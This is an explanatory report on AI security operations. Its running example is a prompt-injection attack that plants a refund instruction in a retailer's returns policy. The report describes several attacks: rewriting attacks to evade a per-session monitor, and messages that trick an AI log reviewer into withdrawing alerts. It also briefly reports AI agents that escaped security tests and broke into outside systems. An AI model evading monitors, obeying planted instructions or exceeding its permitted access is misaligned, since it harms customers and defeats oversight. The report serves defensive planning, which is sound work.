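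A second, harder version of the benchmark used another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to rewrite each attack session that the one-at-a-time check had flagged. The model had up to six tries to get each session past the check. It had to keep details such as file names and web addresses, so the evidence linking the sessions was still there.

| What the model read | Original attacks caught | Rewritten attacks caught | False alarms, ordinary scenarios | False alarms, attack-like scenarios |
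|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Whole log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Shortlist | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

When the model read the whole log at once, it caught five of the 12 attacks that were invisible session by session, but it missed six rewritten attacks that it had caught the other way. No attack was cut off, because every log took up at most 15% of the text the model can accept at once. Azarafrooz attributes the misses to harmless messages drowning out the few bad ones. Together, the three methods caught 21 of the 26 attacks, but a company that ran them all would also get the false alarms from each.

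The shortlist did best, but the evidence for it is thin. With only 26 attacks, the 95% confidence interval for its result on rewritten attacks runs from about 54% to 86%, and the interval for the whole log runs from 32% to 68%. The attack scenarios contained at most 40 messages each and the shortlist had room for 50, so unless the ranking program splits messages into smaller pieces, it may not have left out much. If so, the gain could come from the order of the entries or from the new instructions the model received with the shortlist. Azarafrooz asks readers to treat every number as directional and notes that all the models came from one company.

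Azarafrooz also makes a theoretical case against leaving this work to a SIEM. The attacker's goal shapes the prompts, the prompts shape the agent's actions, and the actions shape the logs. Each step can lose information about the goal but cannot add any. If *I*(*X*; *Y*) is the amount of information that *X* and *Y* share, then

*I*(goal; prompts) ≥ *I*(goal; actions) ≥ *I*(goal; logs).

By this argument, a company should look for attacks in prompts as they arrive, but the inequality holds only if everything in the logs about the attacker came through the prompts. A SIEM also receives login locations, payment details and links between accounts, which don't depend on what the attacker typed. Khilar found this kind of evidence valuable against model extraction. A company can also send its prompts to the SIEM. The benchmark did not include a SIEM.

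Attackers can also use logs to mislead a model that reads them, which is more worrying for a SOC. Azarafrooz describes messages that look harmless one by one but form an instruction to the reviewing model once software joins them into a single transcript. An attacker can also finish with a message claiming that the earlier sessions were an authorised security drill and asking the reviewer to withdraw the alert. The benchmark counts a withdrawn alert as a missed attack. Many SOCs now use language models to sort alerts. They should let those models raise alerts or add to them, but leave closing them to a person who can check whether there was a drill.

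### Containing an attack

Suppose the rule for unchecked refunds fires at one in the morning. The analyst can end the conversation, which takes seconds and affects only one customer. But that leaves the planted line in the returns policy, so the next person who mentions a crushed box will get a refund too.

Revoking the assistant's credential for the payment system stops the loss everywhere. If the assistant uses tokens that last a few minutes, the analyst also has to stop the authorisation server from issuing new ones. The assistant can still answer questions, but honest customers have to wait until morning for their refunds. Revoking the credential does little harm if the alert is false, so the retailer can let the night shift do it without approval.

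Next, the analyst uses the record of retrieved documents to isolate the source. Before removing the returns policy from the index, the analyst should save a copy with its editing history, because that copy is the main evidence of who added the line. The document may still influence the assistant after it is removed. Shah and Kathrotia cite a case in which a web agent read one manipulated product page, saved the instructions to its memory and recalled them later on other websites. If the assistant keeps notes about customers, the analyst must also check those notes and delete any that derive from the bad document.

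The last step is to restore an earlier version of the document, the prompt or the model. A prompt is easy to restore if the retailer keeps old versions. The supplier of a hosted model may no longer offer the old version. Restoring a version doesn't reverse the refunds, so the retailer needs its list of outcomes to do that.

Restoring an agent partway through a task is difficult. Deleting the bad messages from the conversation doesn't reverse the agent's changes to files or recall emails it has sent. Servers that run models can also keep their intermediate calculations for text they have processed, to save time on the next request. In tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, those calculations stayed on the server after someone had removed the text, and they changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. Rebuilding them from the clean text fixed every case. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem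 mainly on servers that keep a session open across many turns, so starting a fresh session is a simple precaution.

The SOC also has to find out whether the same thing happened before. Anthropic had to do this in 2026 after its Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during security tests that someone had mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. That search left out a set of transcripts that should have been included, and nobody noticed a fourth incident in that set, from January, until August. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A quick scan for signs such as web addresses picked out 9.2 million of them. Claude reviewed those and found nothing else as serious.

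The retailer could use the same two stages by filtering its logs for conversations that used version 42 of the returns policy and having a model or a person read only those. The first stage depends on knowing where all the logs are. Anthropic's first search missed an incident because it left out some of the transcripts, so reading the others more carefully would not have found it.

### When the attack won't repeat

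Investigators usually confirm the cause of an incident by reproducing it. Language models make this difficult because they choose their words partly at random. Maiorano ran the same 17 test attacks against the same chatbot five times. Eight attacks worked in every run except the fourth, when ten did. Of the 23 test attacks on an ordinary web application, the same number worked every time.

One failed replay is therefore weak evidence against an attack. If a planted line works in 20% of conversations, five replays will all fail about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). The retailer would need 14 replays for a 95% chance of seeing the attack work at least once. Even then, the replays are informative only if the system hasn't changed since the incident. The supplier may have updated the model, another team may have edited the prompt, and the document search may be returning different passages.

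With the exact prompt, documents and tool results on file, an investigator can run a fair replay by giving the model the same text and changing one thing at a time. If the model issues refunds without checking the order in 4 of 20 runs with the crushed-box line and in none of 20 without it, the line is the likely cause, although a difference that small could still be chance. More runs would settle it and take little effort. The original log is still better evidence of what happened to a particular customer than any number of replays.

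The crushed-box attack may fail by chance in a single test of a fix, so the retailer should run it many times against each new version and record how often it succeeds.

### Published guidance

Little of the official guidance for planning all this covers AI in detail. NIST's general guide to incident response, revised in April 2025, follows the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and applies to any kind of system. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025, is mainly about how AI suppliers and the companies that use AI can voluntarily share information on incidents and flaws. It would help the retailer decide what to tell its supplier and the government, but not how to clean a document index.

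The *AI Incident Response Framework*, published in 2025 by the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, adapts the usual phases of preparation, detection, containment and recovery to AI systems. Companies still have to add details specific to their own setup, such as how to turn off automated refunds and where they keep earlier versions of a prompt.

The retailer can find the gaps in its plan with a drill. Without warning the night shift, testers plant the crushed-box line in a copy of the assistant that uses fake orders. They then measure how long it takes for the alert to arrive and for staff to disable refunds and identify the document. The drill will also show whether the analyst on duty knows that the document index exists, and the retailer loses no money on refunds because the orders are fake.

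## Who is responsible for security at each stage

Recovering from the crushed-box attack requires at least four of the retailer's teams. The SOC turns off refunds, customer service corrects the returns policy, the developers retest the assistant, and the purchasing team asks the supplier whether the model has changed. No team has authority over the others, so the work stops whenever one team thinks the next step is someone else's job. One possible reason security measures are disconnected is that nobody is responsible for the whole lifecycle.

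Surveys find that many companies haven't settled who is responsible for AI security. But companies with clear ownership also tend to have enough staff, a budget and informed senior managers, so it is hard to tell how much assigning an owner would help by itself.

### The AI Security Decisions Report

In the summer of 2026, Zeltser and Yu surveyed over 300 security professionals about how their organisations secure AI. According to Zeltser's *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (2026), the chief information security officer (CISO) or central security leadership was primarily accountable for AI security decisions at fewer than half of the organisations. About a quarter had no primary owner: one in eight respondents said that several leaders shared accountability, and another one in eight said that their organisation had not yet established it.

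Respondents most often secured AI with general-purpose tools and processes they already had, followed by features built into AI and cloud services, controls built in-house, and lastly products made specifically for AI security. A survey by Darktrace, which sells AI security products, found a similar pattern (*The Attack Surface*). To reduce the risks of generative AI, 60% of its respondents' organisations used access controls and 54% used data loss prevention, but only 34% filtered prompts or other inputs and outputs.

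The assets that agents need to work were the least likely to have dedicated controls. For the retailer's assistant, these are the program that connects the model to its tools, the prompts and documents that pass through it, and the refund credential. Respondents also most often named agent identities and runtime data, including prompts, as their biggest worry. A "dedicated" control is one set up specifically for that asset, so a company that protects its agents' credentials well with ordinary access management could truthfully report having no dedicated control for them.

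Respondents whose organisations had not established accountability were about twice as likely as those with an accountable CISO to report no dedicated control for any AI asset. That fits the explanation that unclear ownership leads to missing controls, but the first group contained only about 40 people. A company that has barely started using AI might also have neither an owner nor any controls, without one causing the other.

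SANS Institute's *The AI Security Decisions No One Has Benchmarked Yet* (2026), a press release, invited anyone whose job included securing AI to answer ten questions anonymously through an open link. Because respondents chose to take part, the survey doesn't have the margin of error of about six percentage points that a random sample of 300 would have. Respondents probably think about AI security more than most people, so ownership may be even less settled elsewhere. The survey is better for comparing groups of respondents than for estimating how many companies lack an owner. It also tests the ownership explanation only indirectly, because it covered assets, controls and decision-makers, not whether findings from one stage reach the next.

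### Who is in charge

Other surveys had very different results. In *The CISO Report* by Splunk, which sells SIEM software, 96% of 650 CISOs said they oversee AI governance and risk. Security Magazine reports that another vendor, Acuvity, found that chief information officers led AI security at 29% of organisations, chief data officers at 17%, infrastructure teams at 15% and CISOs at 14.5%.

Both results could be accurate, because overseeing a risk is broader than leading the work on it, and several executives at one company may each believe they oversee it. The security team may still get the blame for decisions it did not make. When Aikido, which sells code security tools, asked who would be accountable if a flaw in AI-generated code caused an incident, 53% of respondents chose the security team, though they could choose more than one answer.

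Interviews in *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) suggest how the gaps arise. Some professionals described departments that did not want responsibility for AI compliance, especially documentation, and thought another department should do it. Technical staff emphasised weaknesses in the system, while marketing and business development staff thought accountability belonged to outside providers or the compliance department. At the retailer, customer service might assume that the developers check the returns policy for planted instructions, while the developers assume that whoever writes the policy does.

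A responsibility matrix can expose such assumptions. It lists people along one side and lifecycle stages along the other, and each cell shows how involved that person is at that stage. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses one but leaves the cells blank because the right entries differ between systems. The retailer could make the head of customer service accountable for the whole assistant, with named people under them responsible for the documents, tests, alerts and supplier contract. The head would settle disputes and could delay a release, but would be too far from the daily work to notice a changed sentence in the returns policy, so the document owner would have to catch such changes.

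### Skills, incentives and speed

A survey of 113 CISOs by IANS, a security research and advisory firm, and Artico Search, a recruitment firm, allows a rough comparison of ownership with other causes. It divided respondents by whether they were optimistic about managing AI risk over the next two years. Okoone's *Better AI security today does not guarantee confidence about tomorrow* gives these results:

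| Condition at the CISO's organisation | Optimistic CISOs | Pessimistic CISOs |
|---|---|---|
| Senior leaders have a fair or good understanding of AI risk | 80% | 48% |
| Ownership of AI governance is clear | 74% | 40% |
| The CISO controls the AI security budget | 81% | 50% |
| The security team is fully staffed | 41% | 9% |

The four gaps range from 31 to 34 percentage points, so ownership does not stand out from the other conditions. Well-run companies may simply be more likely to have all four. The table also shows confidence rather than security, and a recruitment firm has an interest in the finding on staffing. Security Today (2026) reports a larger difference by programme maturity in how CISOs rate their current risk. Those with mature AI security programmes rated it at 3.7 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.8 for those with low-maturity programmes.

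A lack of security skills was already a problem before language models became common. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations, although at some smaller ones the same person did both jobs. Only five organisations had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer about their tools, 22 said they lacked the right ones. Many security analysts assumed that popular machine learning libraries were secure against these attacks because large companies had released them.

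Kumar and colleagues recommended sending logs from machine learning systems to the SIEM and writing detection rules in Sigma. Maiorano was still working on these connections six years later. Most of the organisations Kumar and colleagues interviewed were in security-sensitive fields, so organisations in other fields may have known even less about securing these systems.

Boenisch, Battis and colleagues surveyed practitioners online for *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (2021) and also found low awareness. Awareness rose with years of machine learning experience but not with education level. Appel's figures on practitioners' awareness of attacks come from this study.

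*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies should include security specialists in machine learning projects, but it can't show how many already do. It surveyed only 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference, so some of its evidence is older than the publication date suggests. Participants with education or work experience in security were more likely to worry about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning showed no clear link. Of the six such comparisons in the study, only one, which concerned privacy, would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

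Incentives can prevent action even when everyone knows what to do. In the 2020 interviews, all 28 organisations called the security of AI important to their business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it. *Why 62% of Organizations Still Cannot Scale AI Safely*, written by a CISO for SecurityInfoWatch, describes a chief executive who wants agents in every business unit by the end of the year and a board that doesn't want them to cause a breach. Making that CISO responsible for the agents' security would not resolve the conflict unless the CISO could also delay a launch.

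Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, add that integration, cost and organisational capacity can delay fixes that already exist. Their paper draws on more than 20 leaders and experts, and some of its authors disclose that they work for companies that sell related services. At the retailer, sending the assistant's logs to the SIEM takes up the development team's time, but most of the benefit goes to the SOC, so senior management may have to pay for the work from a shared budget.

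Deploying AI quickly may make both problems worse. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey of 3,600 business decision-makers by the research firm Vanson Bourne. The article quotes the chief executive of Avanade, a technology consultancy, but does not name a sponsor. Among companies that had deployed or expanded AI quickly, 46% reported security, privacy or compliance problems, and 25% could no longer see, control or keep track of what their agents were permitted to do. The article gives no figures for slower companies, so speed may not be the cause. Separately, 37% said AI had caused confusion about who owns a decision.

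Companies are checking AI tools more before deployment. The World Economic Forum's *The trends reshaping cybersecurity* reports that 64% of organisations had a process to assess the security of AI tools in 2026, up from 37% in 2025. In 2026, 40% reviewed tools periodically, 24% assessed them once, and roughly a third had no process. The Forum produces its annual survey with the consultancy Accenture. AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences* reports that the 2026 edition had 804 respondents from 92 countries, including executives, academics and public-sector leaders.

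An assessment can be as simple as a questionnaire sent to a supplier. IANS's *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence* reports that 66% of surveyed CISOs had a dedicated AI policy, but 71% had not tested their AI systems at all. Many of the companies in the Forum's 64% have probably never tried to attack the AI tools they approved.

### AI that nobody approved

An owner can protect only the systems they know about. Employees' use of AI tools without their company's approval is often called shadow AI. Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, interviewed leaders at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations between December 2025 and April 2026 (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026, *From Frontier to Shadow AI*). Leaders at 26 of the organisations described shadow AI as common, and some estimated that 80% or 90% of staff used it. The other organisation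 had blocked unapproved tools early.

Most of this use involved ordinary chatbots for drafting, research and coding help. Staff wanted to save time, and approved tools arrived late or did less than the alternatives. One leader described five-year planning cycles that were too slow for a new technology. Approved tools reduced shadow AI but did not eliminate it, because some employees were already used to other products.

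None of the interviewees reported unapproved agents, but most were senior leaders, who may not know about them. At one organisation, staff had built their own AI systems for searching documents, and management found out only when the staff wanted to share them. An agent that one employee runs alone could stay hidden in the same way.

Unapproved use can also occur inside approved software. Some suppliers switched on AI features before customers had assessed the risks, so a company could have an owner for every approved product but none for a new feature inside one. Some employees also used approved tools and data in ways nobody had assessed, and administrators could install almost anything.

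Leaders described mostly minor incidents, such as staff uploading confidential documents to a public chatbot. Existing tools caught many of these, and at one organisation data loss prevention raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. This supports Zeltser and Yu's decision to leave employees' chatbot use to existing controls. But these controls work less well on personal phones, and several leaders feared that strict bans would drive staff to use their phones instead. Many organisations preferred to provide an approved alternative, and some restricted public tools only after doing so.

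Shadow AI can also affect the support assistant. Suppose an employee uses a personal chatbot to rewrite the returns policy, and the chatbot adds a sentence from a web page that an attacker has altered. The editing history would show the employee but not the chatbot or the page. The retailer can ask staff to declare AI-written text when they upload a document, but staff are more likely to do so if they won't be punished for it.

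### What the supplier controls

Outside suppliers create a security gap that no internal owner can close alone. In a SANS Institute survey distributed by the security vendor Backslash, 42% of leaders named suppliers' responsibility for data as a top concern, and 42% named how well suppliers' products work. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical grid operator whose purchased AI assistant recommends a dangerous action after an attacker tampers with a document source or a model update. In this scenario, unclear responsibility between the supplier and the operator is one factor that weakens the response.

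For the retailer's support assistant, the division looks roughly like this:

| Stage | Supplier controls | Retailer controls | Useful contract terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and purchase | Which models and settings it offers | The assistant's purpose and permissions | Security documentation; new features off by default |
| Data and training | Original training data and parameters | System prompt, documents and any fine-tuning examples | No training on the retailer's data without consent |
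| Testing and release | Tests of the model and its built-in safeguards | Attack tests on the whole assistant | Test results; permission to run attack tests |
| Operation and maintenance | Servers, model updates and monitoring for extraction | Refund limits, credentials and its own logs | Fixed versions; notice of changes; prompt notice of incidents; help with investigations |
| Retirement | When a model version disappears; deletion of stored data | The document index and refund credential | Notice before withdrawal; confirmation of deletion |

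It is easy to forget to get the supplier's permission for security tests. A supplier that monitors for misuse may suspend an account that sends hundreds of prompt injection attempts, which would also disable the live assistant if it uses the same account. The contract should allow these tests, and the retailer should run them from a separate account.

A large customer can negotiate these terms, but a small one may have to accept the supplier's standard contract. It can still compare suppliers before choosing. If none offers fixed versions or useful notice, the retailer will have less warning when the model's behaviour changes, so it should give the assistant fewer permissions.

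Data protection law gives small companies some leverage over their suppliers. When a supplier handles personal data on a company's behalf, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a contract that covers security and the return or deletion of data. The supplier must also report personal data breaches to the company without undue delay. These duties apply to the customer names and addresses in the assistant's conversations, but they would not require the supplier to report that a new model version is easier to manipulate.

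A contract also may not cover the retailer's losses. Suppliers often cap their liability at the fees a customer paid over a recent period. Fraudsters could take £120,000 in one night from an assistant without limits. If the retailer pays £3,000 a month and the cap is 12 months' fees, it could recover at most £36,000 of that. It might recover nothing, because the supplier could point out that the retailer's employee approved the planted line.

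### When the supplier changes the model

A model update can undo the retailer's testing without anyone at the retailer doing anything. To avoid this, the retailer can request a numbered version of the model instead of a general name that always points to the latest one. When the supplier announces a replacement, the work would go like this:

1. The person responsible for the supplier contract tells the developers and the SOC when the old version will disappear.
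2. The developers run the new version in a copy of the assistant with fake orders, and repeat each attack test many times.
3. They compare the results with those of the old version and adjust the prompt if necessary.
4. The SOC checks that its alert rules still work and starts a new baseline for the assistant's behaviour.
5. The head of customer service approves the new version. If it isn't ready in time, the assistant continues without the refund tool.

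The notice period has to be longer than this process. If the tests and fixes take 15 days and the approval committee meets once a month, the retailer may need 45 days. If the supplier gives 14 days' notice, the retailer would have to choose between an untested model and an assistant that can't issue refunds.

A supplier can also change its filters or servers without changing the version number. The retailer could detect some of these changes by running the crushed-box test 50 times a day. Suppose the attack normally works in 2% of runs and an alert goes off after five or more successes in a day. If the rate rose to 20%, the probability of an alert that day would be about 98%. At the normal 2% rate, there would be a false alarm roughly once every ten months. Other weaknesses would need their own tests.

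Sometimes only the supplier can fix a flaw, as with EchoLeak. The retailer then needs to know when the flaw existed so that it can search its logs for that period. Customers cannot do this if the supplier never reveals the dates, even if it fixes the flaw quickly.

### Legal duties and their dates

Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies only to AI systems the Act classes as high-risk. These systems must resist attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, they must also have measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned data, poisoned model components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality.

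The retailer's support assistant is probably not high-risk, since refunds for online purchases are not among the uses the Act lists. An AI system that screens job applicants is generally high-risk. If the retailer bought one, the company that developed it would be the "provider" and would have the main duty under Article 15. The retailer would be the "deployer" and would have to follow the provider's instructions, assign people to oversee the system, monitor it and retain the logs it controls. The retailer could become the provider if it sold the system under its own name or modified it substantially.

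| Text | Who has duties | Status and dates |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Law. The original date was 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to delay it to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI | Developers, system operators and data custodians | Voluntary since January 2025 |
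| ETSI EN 304 223 | The same roles | Voluntary European standard, published in December 2025 |

The ETSI standard grew out of the UK government's code. Both contain 13 principles and state which role should carry out each requirement. A developer creates or adapts a model or system, a system operator puts it to use, and a data custodian controls the data. For the support assistant, the supplier is a developer, while the retailer is both system operator and data custodian. The retailer may also count as a developer because it writes the system prompt and builds the program around the model, so it can't assume that the supplier is responsible for every developer requirement.

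Both texts recommend that developers help operators evaluate model changes, for example through early access and numbered versions. Developers should also tell operators about threats they cannot fix. A supplier may ignore a voluntary text, but the retailer can make parts of it binding by writing them into the contract. Following the ETSI standard does not by itself prove compliance with Article 15. The European Commission asked two other standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for that article.

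The people who do the work also need to know what the law requires of them. Boenisch and colleagues found that the GDPR had no far-reaching effect on how their participants built machine learning systems and left them unsure about several points. If the retailer buys a system for screening applicants, its lawyers will need to turn the Act into specific tasks and say who keeps the logs and who can stop the system.

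### Should developers or deployers carry the main duty?

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts over three rounds in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. For nearly all of the 24 risks, the typical expert rated developers of general-purpose models, governments, regulators and standards bodies as highly or primarily responsible. Experts rated affected members of the public as among the most vulnerable, but at most moderately responsible.

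One argument for making developers responsible for security is that a developer can reduce a risk for every customer at once. If the duty stayed with deployers, the argument goes, thousands of companies would each have to guard against a weakness that only the developer can repair. Developers may also have too little reason to act on their own, because they pay for the safety work and lose time to competitors while much of the benefit goes to others.

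The experts mostly considered much larger harms than false refunds, such as AI-enabled weapons and concentrations of power. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, though Saeri and colleagues say the bank did not influence the analysis. Banks buy a lot of AI, so they would benefit if more of the duty fell on developers.

The argument for holding deployers responsible is that they choose what the model can do. The retailer's supplier has no way to know whether a £400 refund follows the retailer's policy, and it did not connect the assistant to the payment system. Buyers may also use a supplier's responsibility as a reason to do nothing. One organisation in the 2020 interviews bought machine learning as a service and said of its providers, "we expect them to provide these robust algorithms and platforms". Microsoft's Nadella also holds buyers responsible,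 a position that suits Microsoft as a supplier but is also sensible for buyers to take.

Saeri and colleagues define responsibility by who ought to act, who has the skills and resources to act, and whose actions contribute to the harm. By all three criteria, the supplier is responsible for a backdoor in the original model, and the retailer is responsible for a refund tool with no spending limit. They share responsibility for prompt injection, because the supplier can make the model harder to fool but only the retailer can limit how much money it can spend. The supplier should bear more of the loss if it knows that a new version is easier to fool and doesn't warn its customers, but the retailer should bear more if it receives that warning and still leaves the refund tool on without limits.

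## How to connect the measures across the lifecycle

Naming an owner settles who should act, but the owner of the retailer's returns policy can remove a planted line only if somebody reports it. A company therefore also needs set procedures for sharing information between teams. It would start by listing its AI systems, because it cannot connect the measures around a system it has not listed.

### One register of AI systems

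ETSI (2025) requires organisations to keep an inventory of their AI assets and the dependencies between them. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) adds each production model's owner, data, risks and importance. Thapa and colleagues, who study critical infrastructure, argue that incident teams should treat prompts, document sources and tool permissions as things an attacker can compromise, just like models and data. A useful inventory would list those too.

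The entry for the support assistant might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of customer service |
| Purpose and limits | Answers customers; refunds up to £200 an order and £2,000 a day |
| Model and supplier | Exact version, contract end date and the supplier's security contact |
| System prompt | Version 31, which the developers edit |
| Documents it reads | Returns policy (customer service); product sheets (nightly feed from wholesalers) |
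| Tools and credentials | Order lookup and refunds; one credential for the payment system |
| Copies of its data | Document index, backups, stored conversations, the supplier's servers |
| Last tests and exercise | Dates, results and the configuration tested |

An AI bill of materials could fill in the register's technical fields, but not those for people or permissions. The fields on documents and tools are useful in an emergency. For example, if the call centre has its own AI tool that reads the same returns policy, a search of the register shows that the planted line affects both systems.

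Registers go out of date unless something forces people to update them. The retailer could refuse to issue credentials or pay suppliers for any AI system that isn't in the register. This would still miss employees who use their own chatbots. A good spot check from SANS is to pick a service account at random and time how long it takes to find out what the account did in the last 90 days and what it can reach.

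### Why most controls recur

RAND's *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) includes a table that matches safeguards to each phase of a system's life. Eleven control families recur throughout. Four others appear only in some phases: output monitoring and secure deployment start in the second phase, runtime monitoring starts in the third, and decommissioning appears only in the first and last.

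RAND explains that the repetition is deliberate, because people have to apply the same safeguard differently at each stage and a gap in any phase can undermine the whole system. The published table contains only tick marks. For the retailer, four of the recurring families could mean this:

| Control family | Design | Develop | Deploy | Operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | Decide who may edit the returns policy | Restrict who can edit the prompt | Issue the refund credential | Review who still has access |
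| Data provenance | Choose which sources to trust | Record who changed each document | Check the index against those records | Check every nightly update |
| Logging | Decide what an investigator will need | Build the records into the program | Confirm that they reach the SIEM | Notice when they stop arriving |
| Incident response and change management | Decide who may turn off refunds | Build the switch | Test the switch | Use it, and review changes |

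Each measure in a row depends on the ones before it. The night shift can't use a switch that the developers never built, and the developers won't build one unless somebody asks for it during design. A company that treats each phase as a separate checklist could tick "incident response" on all four without having a working switch.

The table doesn't show which controls to put first, since 54 of its 60 boxes are ticked. To set priorities, RAND ranks the controls within each phase by how much risk they might reduce, using two published lists of threats. It presents the ranking as a starting point, because a company's own risks may differ.

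### A row for every threat

Next, the retailer creates a table with one row for each threat to the assistant. Each row links the threat to a control, a signal (the record that shows something is wrong), an alert rule, a response and an owner.

No single guide fills in the whole row. RAND's tables for the operating phase cover the first two columns, for example by pairing prompt injection with regular monitoring of interactions with the model, and explain why each control matters. They have no columns for which record to look for, what should raise an alert, or who responds. The Coalition for Secure AI provides sample responses and pairs types of record with the threats they reveal, such as records of document searches with poisoned document stores. The guide from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, names the teams likely to carry out each step, which is a precedent for the owner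 column. The company usually has to write the alert rules itself.

The sample responses need work before anyone relies on them. The Coalition for Secure AI's procedure for prompt injection starts by scanning text for known attack templates. For a match in a customer message, it suspends the session; for one in a retrieved document, it tightens filtering or removes the document; and for one in an agent configuration, it takes the agent offline. The procedure then alerts the SOC, logs the incident and ends.

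The crushed-box line matches no template, so the procedure would end at the first decision. Even when the procedure works, no step notifies the document's owner, although the framework calls for follow-up actions with owners elsewhere. The sample also uses a step type that is missing from the framework's own description of the CACAO playbook format, so the retailer would probably have to correct the sample before loading it into automation software.

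### Two attacks, column by column

In the first attack, somebody has added the crushed-box line to the returns policy. In the second, an attacker steals a wholesaler's login and sends 300 altered product sheets through the nightly feed. The only alteration is a new helpline number, so the sheets contain no instructions. The attacker answers that number and asks customers who call for their card details.

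| Column | Planted instruction in the returns policy | Poisoned update to the product sheets |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A second person approves policy changes; the payment program refuses refunds without an order lookup | New sheets wait in a separate copy while a program compares phone numbers with an approved list |
| Signal | A refused refund, with the versions of the documents the assistant read | An unlisted number, or the count of sheets changed |
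| Alert rule | Any refund refused for a missing lookup | Any unlisted number, or more than 50 changed sheets in a night |
| Response | Turn off refunds, save the policy and its history, restore the earlier version, find other conversations that used it | Stop the feed, restore the last good sheets, find and warn customers who received the number |
| Owner | Returns policy manager | Product data manager |

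The attacks need separate rows because a defence against one may do nothing about the other. The payment program can't stop the assistant from reading out a false phone number, and a product sheet contains little that a prompt injection classifier would detect. An attacker could avoid the limit of 50 by changing ten sheets a night, but the check on phone numbers would still catch each one.

A missing hand-off can break the first chain at almost any point. Suppose the payment program writes its refusals only to a log that developers read after a crash. No money leaves, so the finance team notices nothing, and the line stays in the policy. The assistant may also keep telling customers that their refunds are coming. If the refusal reaches the SOC without the document versions, the analyst knows something went wrong but not where to look.

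The alert then has to reach a person. In July 2026, AI agents that had escaped from a security test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset. According to SANS, Hugging Face's tools raised alerts over the weekend, but at the wrong severity, so nobody on call was paged. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that it has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. The alert for the retailer's refused refund also needs a severity, and someone has to check that alerts at that severity page the night shift.

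The last hand-off in the first chain is easy to miss. The assistant searches an index copied from the company's documents, so if the analyst deletes the line from the index without telling customer service, the next nightly rebuild copies it back from the original policy.

The second chain starts outside the company. The wholesaler may discover the stolen login first and email its usual contact in purchasing, who is on holiday. A signature on the feed would not help, because the sheets come from the wholesaler's real account. Staff may also let urgent product recalls skip the waiting area, so an attacker who marks the update as urgent would avoid the check.

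Recovery can also fail. ETSI recommends that operators be able to restore a known good state, but if the retailer keeps backups for seven days and a customer reports the false number on the tenth day, every backup contains it. Restoring the sheets also doesn't help customers who have already written the number down. Customer service can warn them only if the conversation records show which sheet the assistant used and which version.

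For each hand-off, the retailer should therefore specify what one team sends, who receives it, how quickly, and what the recipient must do with it. For the first attack, the SOC would send the policy manager the document version and the suspect line within an hour, and the incident would stay open until the manager had corrected the original document.

### Release conditions that reach the operations team

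Suppose testers run the crushed-box attack 200 times before a release. In four runs, the model requests a refund without looking up the order, and the payment program rejects all four requests. The testers could record this as a pass, since the attack never succeeded.

The SOC needs to know that the model follows the line about 2% of the time, that only the payment program stops the refund, and that a refused refund is the sign to watch for. Then, if a developer later proposes loosening the payment program's rules, someone will know what depends on them. ETSI recommends that a system's documentation include its guardrails, likely failure modes and a suggested review frequency, all of which the SOC could use.

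The retailer can also block release until the hand-off works, even if the model passes every attack test. In the last test before launch, a refused refund must trigger an alert of the right severity in the SIEM, and an analyst must turn off refunds in the test copy.

### Retesting after a change

Test results describe one configuration, and any of four changes can make them out of date.

| What changed | Example | What to do |
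|---|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier replaces the model | Rerun every attack test and recalibrate the detectors |
| System prompt | The developers add a line on Christmas deliveries | Rerun the attack tests with all the tools connected |
| Tool | The assistant can now change delivery addresses | Add rows to the threat table, then test the new tool together with the old ones |
| Data source | Customer reviews join the document search | Find out who can write to the source, then plant test instructions there |

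The last change may be the most serious, although it looks harmless, because it lets any customer who can post a review add text to the assistant's input. Previously, an attacker had to get a line into a company document.

ETSI requires risk management to cover any new setting at any stage, and recommends logging changes to system prompts. For customer products, RAND's guide goes further and tells organisations to document and review all changes to training data, model code and configurations. Neither clearly covers a new document source, so the retailer should name such sources in its own rules.

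People forget to report small changes, so it is better to detect them automatically. The testers could store a fingerprint with each set of results:

fingerprint = hash(model version, system prompt, list of tools, list of data sources)

If the live assistant's fingerprint differs from the one in the latest test results, a program blocks the release or alerts the developers. The fingerprint covers the list of sources but not their contents, because the product sheets change every night and have their own checks. It also cannot detect changes the supplier makes to the model without renaming it.

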